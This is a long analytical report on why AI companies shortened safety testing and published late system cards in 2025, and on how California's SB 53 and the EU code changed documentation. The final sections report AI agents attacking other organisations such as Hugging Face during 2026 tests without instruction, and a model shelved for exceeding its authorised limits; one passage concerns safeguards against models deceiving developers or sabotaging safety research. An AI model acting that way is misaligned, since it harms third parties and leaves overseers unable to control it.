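OpenAI did not blame competition. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the FT story, a spokesperson directed it to the updated Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI attributes its faster releases to advances in reasoning. That explanation is compatible with competitive pressure, because better methods made more frequent releases possible and rivals gave the company a reason to make them.

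A former employee told Obsolete that details of OpenAI's safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. If that was typical, staff and outside testers could see that a schedule was short without knowing why managers had shortened it. Even the sources' remark about competitive pressures may have been partly a guess.

### Google's reasons for moving faster

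Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April 2025 that the company's faster pace of releases was part of an effort to keep up with the AI industry. This is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint because she spoke under her own name and helped to run the product.

As reported, Doshi spoke of the industry as a whole. She gave a different reason for the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card: Google still considered the model experimental. Her remark therefore links rivalry to the speed of launches, but not directly to the late documentation. Rivalry and late documentation could still be related, because a company that launches more models has more cards to write. Google published the overdue cards for 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro a day apart, which fits that possibility.

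An internal memo suggests that Google's leadership felt the pressure strongly. In late February, about a month before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, co-founder Sergey Brin wrote to the Gemini team that "competition has accelerated immensely and the final race to A.G.I. is afoot", 9to5Google reported. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people across a wide range of tasks.) He said the company would have to "turbocharge" its efforts.

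Brin also recommended working about 60 hours a week, though Fortune reported that he warned that working more risked burnout. He wanted staff in the office at least every weekday. According to The Verge, he asked for simpler solutions and faster work, and complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds", where "punts" means evasive answers. He wrote that Google should "trust our users" and stop building "nanny products".

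The memo came about five weeks after R1, and Brin's statement that competition had accelerated fits the idea that DeepSeek sharpened the rivalry. But he named no competitor in the passages that these outlets quoted. xAI released Grok 3 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month, so he could have been responding to several recent launches. According to 9to5Google, Brin had been taking a more active part in Google's AI work since early 2023, two years before R1.

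His complaint about filters concerned what Google's products refuse to do, not whether Google tests models for dangerous capabilities or publishes the results. Still, staff may find it harder to ask for more time when a co-founder describes safeguards as nannying. There is no public evidence that the memo changed the testing or documentation of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Two outside experts also blamed competition but did not single out DeepSeek. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first, best and dominant was "more prevalent than it used to be". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that companies unable to keep their basic promises were releasing models too quickly "in their competitive rush to dominate the field". Both were inferring the companies' motives from their conduct.

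### The clause on rivals in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's framework of 15 April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour. The clause appears under the heading "Marginal risk", meaning the extra risk a model adds when similar ones already exist.

The clause applies if another company develops or releases a system with "high" or "critical" capability in an area that OpenAI tracks, such as biological weapons, without comparable safeguards. A high capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a critical one creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

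OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges that it is making the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other company's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. For example, a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving advice on a pathogen achieves less if an unfiltered model gives equally good advice for free. The public acknowledgement would also let outsiders object.

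A weakness of the clause is that it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the other company's conduct. If a rival has no safeguards, even a light filter is more protective. OpenAI wrote that it included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but several companies using the same rule could still lower their standards in turn. The main protection is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

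Rivals' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions in a more routine way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI's promise of a public acknowledgement does not cover this review.

The clause could easily apply to a future DeepSeek model, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. But OpenAI did not name DeepSeek, and the clause would also apply to a company such as xAI, which launched Grok 3 without publishing any safety results.

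R1 probably could not have triggered the clause, because it would have fallen short of the "high" threshold. By DeepSeek's measurements, it performed about as well as o1, and OpenAI wrote in the same framework that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity.

The clause also covers safeguards, and does not permit OpenAI to shorten its tests or publish a system card late. OpenAI published the clause after launching deep research and GPT-4.1, and after METR had tested o3. The clause shows that by April 2025 OpenAI regarded a competitor's conduct as a legitimate reason to change its own requirements, but not that OpenAI had already acted on that view or that it had DeepSeek in mind.

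OpenAI's other reference to competition in the framework is milder. The company gave the growing number of frontier model developers as a reason to share its safety methods and contribute to common efforts. DeepSeek was presumably one of those developers.

### Later testimony

No later interview, sworn testimony, court filing or study appears to name DeepSeek as a reason for shorter safety testing. This counts slightly against the claim that DeepSeek caused the lapses, because the FT's anonymous sources could have blamed it with little risk, and Altman was willing to name it in January when he said that OpenAI would bring releases forward.

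The silence is not strong evidence, however, because a company has little to gain from admitting that any competitor led it to cut safety work, and the documents that would reveal its reasons are private.

The most useful documents would be OpenAI's schedules for deep research from mid-January 2025. If OpenAI had planned to release the system card on launch day, then moved only the launch earlier after R1 came out, DeepSeek would be a likely cause of the card's delay. If OpenAI had always planned to publish the card weeks after the launch, R1 could not explain the delay.

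## Which other causes fit the evidence?

Rivalry among American companies and the weakness of their promises fit more of the cases than the other explanations do, because both existed before and after DeepSeek released R1. The political change in Washington, the faster development of reasoning models and the loss of safety staff each fit some of the cases. These causes would lead to lapses at different companies and at different times.

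| Explanation | How it would lead to a lapse | Who should lapse, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Companies expect less scrutiny and put less effort into safety reports | All American developers, from January 2025 or soon after the November 2024 election |
| Reasoning models | Frequent new versions leave less time to test and document each one | Developers of reasoning models, from September 2024 |
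| Organisation | Nobody with enough authority insists on more time | Companies with few or departing safety staff |
| Money and domestic rivalry | A late launch costs a company customers or investors | All the leading American companies, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 |
| Weak obligations | A late or missing card carries no penalty | Any company at any time, mainly with previews and smaller models |

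### The change of government in Washington

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI, on 20 January 2025, as the White House reported to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). DeepSeek released R1 the same day. Every lapse that began later followed both events, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

The order had never required companies to publish system cards. Section 4.2 of the text on GovInfo required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of any red-teaming on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, unless the government set a different threshold. The section set no minimum testing time.

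The government had also done little to enforce the order. According to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Commerce Department sent companies one mandatory survey, in January 2024. That September it proposed quarterly reports, which officials would keep confidential. The law firm Hinckley Allen warned that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for ignoring the rule, but it was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order.

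The revocation could still have had an indirect effect. A company that must send its test results to the government has to write them up, which leaves less work for a public card. Revoking the order also showed companies that the new administration cared less about such reports.

Nolan and Kahn suggested that safety standards might be slipping because technology companies and some governments increasingly saw safety procedures as an obstacle to innovation. Vice President JD Vance made this attitude explicit at a summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, according to The Spectator's transcript, and CIO Dive reported that he wanted a "deregulatory flavor" in the discussions. *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reports that the United States did not join the more than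 60 countries, including China, that signed a declaration on responsible AI.

However, Vance was attacking regulation, not voluntary safety reports, and he spoke nine days after OpenAI launched deep research without a system card. Politics also cannot explain why Anthropic, under the same government, published its cards on launch day. xAI may have had the least to fear from Washington, since Musk was then leading Trump's Department of Government Efficiency. But the order was still in force when xAI launched Grok-2 without safety results in August 2024, and when OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o.

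The missing model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash fits the political explanation better than the DeepSeek one. Google first released the model in December 2024, after Trump had won the election but before DeepSeek released R1. Google did not cite politics as a reason, though.

### Shorter development cycles

Developers used to make a much better model mainly by training a larger one from scratch. To make a reasoning model, they can instead start from an existing model, give it problems with checkable answers, and reinforce the ways of thinking that lead to correct answers. OpenAI used this method, called reinforcement learning, on a large scale for o3. New versions could therefore follow quickly, "sometimes without major new training runs", as OpenAI wrote in April 2025.

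The cycle had shortened to about 20 weeks per model generation, judging by OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework. The company would consider AI research critically dangerous if, among other things, it produced a "generational" improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gave four weeks as an example of that faster pace.

The six months of testing that the FT reported for GPT-4 would not fit in a 20-week cycle, so a company that wanted to release each generation before finishing the next had to test faster. But METR had only 15 days with o3, about a tenth of those 20 weeks, so the shorter cycle does not explain why testing had to shrink to days.

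The number of launches may have mattered as much as the length of each release cycle. OpenAI released o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3 within eleven weeks in early 2025. Each needed tests, a release decision and possibly a system card, and some of the same staff presumably worked on several of them.

Frequent releases also make it harder to distinguish a new model from an update. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, and Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro twice in about three months. A company can treat each step as too small for a full report even if the steps add up to a large change. The revoked executive order had a similar weakness. Its threshold depended on computing power, so a model that became much more capable with little extra training might have stayed below it.

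This explanation fits deep research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, which all used the new technique of step-by-step reasoning. It also fits METR's tests of earlier checkpoints of o1, which took place months before R1 came out. It does not fit GPT-4o or Grok-2, which came out before the first reasoning models. Nor does it fit GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were not reasoning models. Anthropic published the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on time, even though that model could also reason step by step.

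OpenAI responded to the faster pace by automating its tests and having experts carry out "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things. Automation saves time on repeated tests, but much less on the slower work METR's staff did by hand.

The framework calls the deeper checks "periodic", so OpenAI could release a model between them. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person familiar with the testing of o3, who told the FT: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." The remark is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI had merely become more efficient, though this person may have undervalued the automated work.

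Automated testing is also a poor excuse for a missing card, because a company that can run its safety tests quickly should be able to publish at least the main results on launch day. OpenAI took 30 days to publish any safety scores for GPT-4.1.

### Safety staff and the power to delay a launch

OpenAI lost many of its senior safety staff in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, left in May, and the company disbanded the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In July, OpenAI reassigned the head of its preparedness team, which tests for dangerous capabilities. The co-founder John Schulman, the policy adviser Miles Brundage and the safety lead Lilian Weng left between August and November.

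Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on safety were being "increasingly marginalized". His concerns had begun before November 2023, when the board briefly dismissed Altman and three directors focused on safety lost their seats. He acknowledged that he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes.

Such losses could shorten testing because someone has to argue for a delay, and a new or junior manager may find it harder than a founder would to hold up a launch. The preparedness team lost another head in about late March 2025, shortly before METR tested o3. OpenAI said it had divided the team's work among several groups and put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group. That may have made responsibilities clearer, but the group's new chair had led it for only about two months when o3 came out.

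The order of events counts against this explanation. Sutskever and Leike left days after the GPT-4o launch, so their absence cannot have caused the rushed testing before it, or the even earlier rushed work that William Saunders described. Rushed testing may have helped drive some of these people out, which would make their departures partly a result of the company's priorities. OpenAI also published full system cards on launch day for o1 and o3, after most of these people had left.

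Formal authority explains little of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advisory group's request for more testing, but Anthropic's chief executive also helps decide whether to release a model.

The people who work at each company may matter more than its rules. Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, although Schulman had left Anthropic by February 2025. If the staff most concerned about testing tend to make that move, the gap between the two companies will grow. This cannot explain Google's late model card, however, since Google does not seem to have lost staff in a similar way.

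### Investors and rivals at home

At the end of March 2025, OpenAI announced a funding round that valued it at $300 billion, a figure City AM cited in its story about the o3 tests. Investors at that valuation expect rapid growth, and a late flagship model could disappoint them. OpenAI released o3 about two weeks after the announcement, so it no longer needed the launch to win the investment, but managers still had to justify the valuation. OpenAI may have felt more pressure earlier in the year, during negotiations. No public statement connects the funding with the testing schedule.

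Dependence on investors also poorly predicts which companies lapsed. Google published its safety documentation late even though it could fund its AI work from its own profits, while Anthropic needed outside money and published on time.

Competition for customers fits the evidence better. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT forced established technology companies to catch up or see their profitable businesses become obsolete. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta had closed the gap by February 2025, after spending tens of billions of dollars. Fortune called DeepSeek a newcomer to this contest. The older rivalry could therefore explain hurried launches from 2023 and 2024 as well as those of spring 2025.

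The rivalry was also unusually bitter that spring. Adamson and Madhani reported that an investor group led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit behind OpenAI and that Altman had quickly rejected the offer. xAI launched Grok 3 a few days later.

Competition among American AI companies remained fierce long after R1. In December 2025, Altman declared a company-wide "code red" over competition, especially from Google, according to SpaceDaily's *OpenAI declares ChatGPT 'code red' over stiff competition* (2025). He postponed other projects, including advertising in ChatGPT, so competition can delay some products as well as speed up others. The declaration came more than seven months after o3's launch, so it is only weak evidence of what OpenAI feared in spring 2025.

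Price can only partly separate DeepSeek's influence from that of American rivals. R1 stood out for its low cost, so it should have put the most pressure on cheaper models. GPT-4.1 fits this prediction, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 fit it less well because Google and xAI promoted them mainly for their abilities. R1 also challenged American companies in reasoning, however, so this comparison does not rule out its influence on the Gemini and Grok launches.

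### Promises without penalties

None of the voluntary commitments carried a penalty or clearly defined what counted as a release. If these gaps contributed to the lapses, the lapses should cluster where the wording was vaguest, and they do. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and xAI launched Grok 3 as a beta. The same pattern appeared in 2024, when xAI labelled Grok-2 a beta and OpenAI released GPT-4o in stages.

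But weak promises only reduce the consequences of a lapse, and a company still needs a reason to lapse. Anthropic had signed the same three texts as OpenAI and Google and still published its cards on time. The wording of the promises also hadn't changed since May 2024, so it can't explain why late and missing cards became more common in early 2025, if they did.

The companies were partly responsible for the weakness of the rules. In 2024, OpenAI and Google lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made some of their promises legally binding. Commercial pressure could therefore lead to lapses both by encouraging companies to hurry and by encouraging them to oppose rules that would have slowed them down. Kevin Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that lawmakers would have to create transparency requirements that "companies can't shirk", and binding rules came only later.

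### Where causes combine and the evidence cannot choose

Several causes could have contributed to the late card for deep research. The product ran on an early version of o3, which reinforcement learning had made good enough to sell. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to launch quickly, its voluntary commitments set no deadline for the card, and its leaders had the authority to launch without it. If any one of these conditions had been different, the card might have come out with the product.

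DeepSeek and the political change are the hardest to separate, and they may have reinforced each other. R1 made it easier to argue that safety rules would help China overtake the United States, and the new administration was receptive to that argument. Brundage had warned when he left OpenAI in October 2024 that treating AI as a race between countries would make companies more likely to cut corners on safety. A competitor of DeepSeek based outside the United States would make a useful comparison, but OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic are all American.

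R1 was a reasoning model, so either DeepSeek's influence or the spread of the reasoning technique could explain faster launches in early 2025. The spread of the technique fits the evidence slightly better, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model four months before R1, and METR already had little time with that model. For deep research, which came out 13 days after R1, the two explanations fit about equally well.

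DeepSeek's influence on Google is just as hard to distinguish from that of American competitors. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro nine weeks after R1, five weeks after Grok 3, and four weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Google hurried the launch, the public release dates don't show which of these models prompted it to.

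## Did later laws and incidents change what companies did?

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards with their main releases, and OpenAI had begun to document smaller ones too. Competition had not eased, but California and the European Union had made some of the companies' voluntary promises legally binding. This supports the view that weak obligations contributed to the lapses of spring 2025. The support is only moderate because some of the improvement came before these legal requirements.

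The rivalry was still intense. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI believed it had finally pulled ahead in AI-powered coding, which she called one of the industry's most closely watched races.

### California's law

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to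 which outside testers were involved. Developers can publish this information in a system card instead of a separate report.

The law makes no exception for previews or experimental models. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for someone else to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the law had applied in March 2025, Google might have argued that it released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to collect feedback, but that would have been hard to argue for a model that anyone could use for free.

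SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in the federal order that President Trump revoked. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't avoid the threshold by building a reasoning model on top of an older one. But a small, efficient model can fall below it. OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell whether the law would have required a report on that model.

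SB 53 still leaves much to the developer. It sets no minimum testing time and does not require outside testing. Each large developer decides when a modification is substantial enough to report and explains its criteria in its own safety framework. The required risk summaries cover only catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore comply without mentioning everyday problems such as those SplxAI found in GPT-4.1.

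A large developer must also follow its own framework. If it doesn't, or fails to publish a required report, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. One such penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, and far less for the largest. A penalty of this size is unlikely to outweigh the value of an early launch, although a public lawsuit might.

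SB 53's whistleblower protections could also produce better evidence about rushed testing. Developers may not punish employees who assess the most serious risks if they tell the Attorney General about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The Financial Times had to rely on unnamed people for its story about o3. With SB 53's protection, some of them might have been able to take documents to an official, but only if the short testing schedule had broken the law or created such a danger.

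The legislators found that the major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers" reported consistently or in enough detail. This reason for the law matches the argument about weak obligations. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the releases discussed here.

### The European code

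The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to meet them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties apply either way, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

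Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market. They send a detailed report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. The company must also describe the access and other resources it gave its own test teams and outsiders.

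| | California's SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary if necessary for assessing or reducing the risks |
| Deadline | At or before release | By release, with a possible delay of up to 15 business days |
| Outside testing | The developer states how far outsiders took part | Required, with exceptions |
| Testing time | No minimum | At least 20 business days given as suitable for most tests |
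| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

The code is stricter about testing but requires less public disclosure. A company can delay its full report by 15 business days only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report explaining the decision to release. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after the launch, so it would have missed even the extended deadline by a day. However, Google would have had to send the full report to the regulator and might never have had to publish most of it.

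The 20 business days are an example rather than a fixed minimum. The guideline applies to the company's own test teams as well as to outsiders, who must have adequate time to design, run and analyse their tests. The British government institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, six months after the duties began to apply. This suggests that the guideline was not yet normal practice for everyone who tests a model, but it does not prove a breach, because other testers may have had longer.

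Samwald and colleagues ask testers to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and they list fine-tuning as one method. This is closer to OpenAI's rule of April 2025 than to its older promise. But they also want testers to have the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings.

The code would not clearly have exempted GPT-4.1 from the public summary and outside testing. A signatory can skip both for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one, but only if the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Because GPT-4.1 beat o1 at fixing real software, OpenAI would have had to show that the improvement was minor and did not materially raise the risk, or argue that GPT-4.1 was not among the most advanced models and so fell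 outside these rules.

The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, test a model itself, issue fines or order a company to withdraw a model. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the first choice and the formal powers as a fallback. The Commission may also lack the staff to do more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate.

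### Whether the system cards came back

OpenAI's treatment of smaller releases has changed the most. Its *Deployment safety* website lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card for an update of 29 October 2026, another for GPT-6.1 Terra, and separate cards for an image generator and a voice model.

| Type of release | Spring 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major OpenAI model | o3, 16 April: card on launch day | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February: card on launch day |
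| Major Anthropic model | Claude Opus 4, 22 May: card on launch day | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February: card on launch day |
| Limited first release by OpenAI | Deep research, 2 February: card 23 days later | GPT-5.6, June: separate card for the preview |
| Smaller model or update from OpenAI | GPT-4.1, 14 April: no card | GPT-6 Luna, updated 29 October: addendum to the existing card |

The first two rows show no change because both companies met this standard before any law required it, though they differed in how much they published. According to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Anthropic published a 212-page card for Opus 4.6, while OpenAI published far fewer words and benchmarks for its model.

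The last two rows are better evidence, though they have limits. OpenAI's list includes only what the company chose to document, so a release without a card would not appear on it. OpenAI also began the new practice before SB 53 took effect, publishing an addendum for GPT-5.1 in November 2025. By then the European duties already applied and California's governor had signed SB 53, so OpenAI may have been preparing for both. It had also faced months of criticism over GPT-4.1.

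Google and xAI had more to change. Google improved before any of the new rules applied, documenting its May 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Pro within three days. That looks like a response to criticism, or a result of having already written the first model card. xAI published its card for Grok 4 on 20 August 2025, 18 days after the European duties began to apply, but researchers at rival companies had been complaining since July that it was missing.

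The clearest sign of a law's influence also comes from xAI, which issued a new safety framework days before SB 53 took effect and said it complied with the law. This suggests that a legal deadline prompted xAI to act after a voluntary one had failed to, though a company can write a framework to satisfy a law without testing its models any better.

### Evidence from the Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score AI developers each year on 100 measures of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published in December, gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI was in a bottom group that averaged 15. The researchers reported in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) that openness had fallen since 2024.

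These results provide little evidence about the effects of the new laws. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3 among the models behind the scores. The index is therefore a second assessment of the releases of spring 2025, and it confirms that xAI disclosed much less than its main rivals.

Anthropic published long safety reports on time, yet it landed in the same group as OpenAI and Google because the index covers far more than safety tests. The researchers also compiled Anthropic's information themselves, whereas OpenAI and Google submitted their own. The decline since 2024 also calls for caution, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team had added new measures and made several old ones harder to meet.

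### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that at that level the framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

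OpenAI said it had complied. It argued that the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card.

This defence has two problems. First, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Second, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework's text ambiguous at all, and if it was unclear, OpenAI could have corrected it before the launch.

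However, the law protects good-faith statements about compliance that are reasonable in the circumstances. Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI's reading meets that standard, because the dispute is about what the company meant by its own words. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

Unlike critics of Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 in 2025, who had no safety report to examine, critics of GPT-5.3-Codex had a system card published on launch day, a framework to compare it with, and a law that made a mismatch between the two punishable. But Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, stressed "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company writes the framework itself and may change it.

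Companies can also omit the main risk from a report that the law requires. Under a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, large online platforms must assess and report on the dangers of their services each year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that the social network X had produced three of these reports without mentioning Grok, although the chatbot was built into the network. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Vergnolle argues that the law required X to cover Grok. X decided what its reports should include, much as OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 did not need a system card, but X was legally required to report.

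### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause when it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that the company eased its restrictions to avoid slowing down.

This links rivalry to a weaker safety promise more directly than any public statement about the missing or late cards of 2025, and it comes from the company with the best documentation record that spring. Anthropic's reasoning is somewhat persuasive, because a careful developer that stops alone may let less careful ones set the pace. But several companies could reason the same way, and then none of them would stop. The clause on rivals in OpenAI's April 2025 framework relies on a milder version of this reasoning.

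SB 53 did not prevent the change, because it lets a large developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the same month, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with its 212-page system card. Competition had therefore affected what Anthropic promised to do about a dangerous model, but not its willingness to publish test results. The law now required Anthropic to publish them, and doing so had always been part of its reputation.

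### The attacks of 2026 and a withheld model

During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other organisations without being told to. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attacks led to the first serious use of the EU's new powers. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal demands for information about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

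Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to what happened. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the European market.

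California's law has a similar gap. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most of its definitions of such an incident involve injury, death or catastrophic damage. A break-in that hurts nobody might count only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Signatories of the European code, by contrast, must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

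In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen links the danger to competition, which she describes as tough and worldwide, and warns that companies under pressure could release products they have not tested enough. Her warning is a regulator's opinion, not evidence from inside a company, but it shows that the complaint of spring 2025 persisted after documentation became a legal duty.

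In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October. Its rivals were still launching new models at the time, so competition does not always override a bad test result.

The attacks probably influenced the decision more than the new documentation rules did. Neither SB 53 nor the European code sets a score at which a company must cancel a launch, and a model that exceeds its authority is an obvious worry for a company whose agents have just broken into another firm. Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because customers could already use GPT-6 Astra. In spring 2025, by contrast, o3 was OpenAI's next flagship, and no comparable incident had shown what a failed test might lead to.
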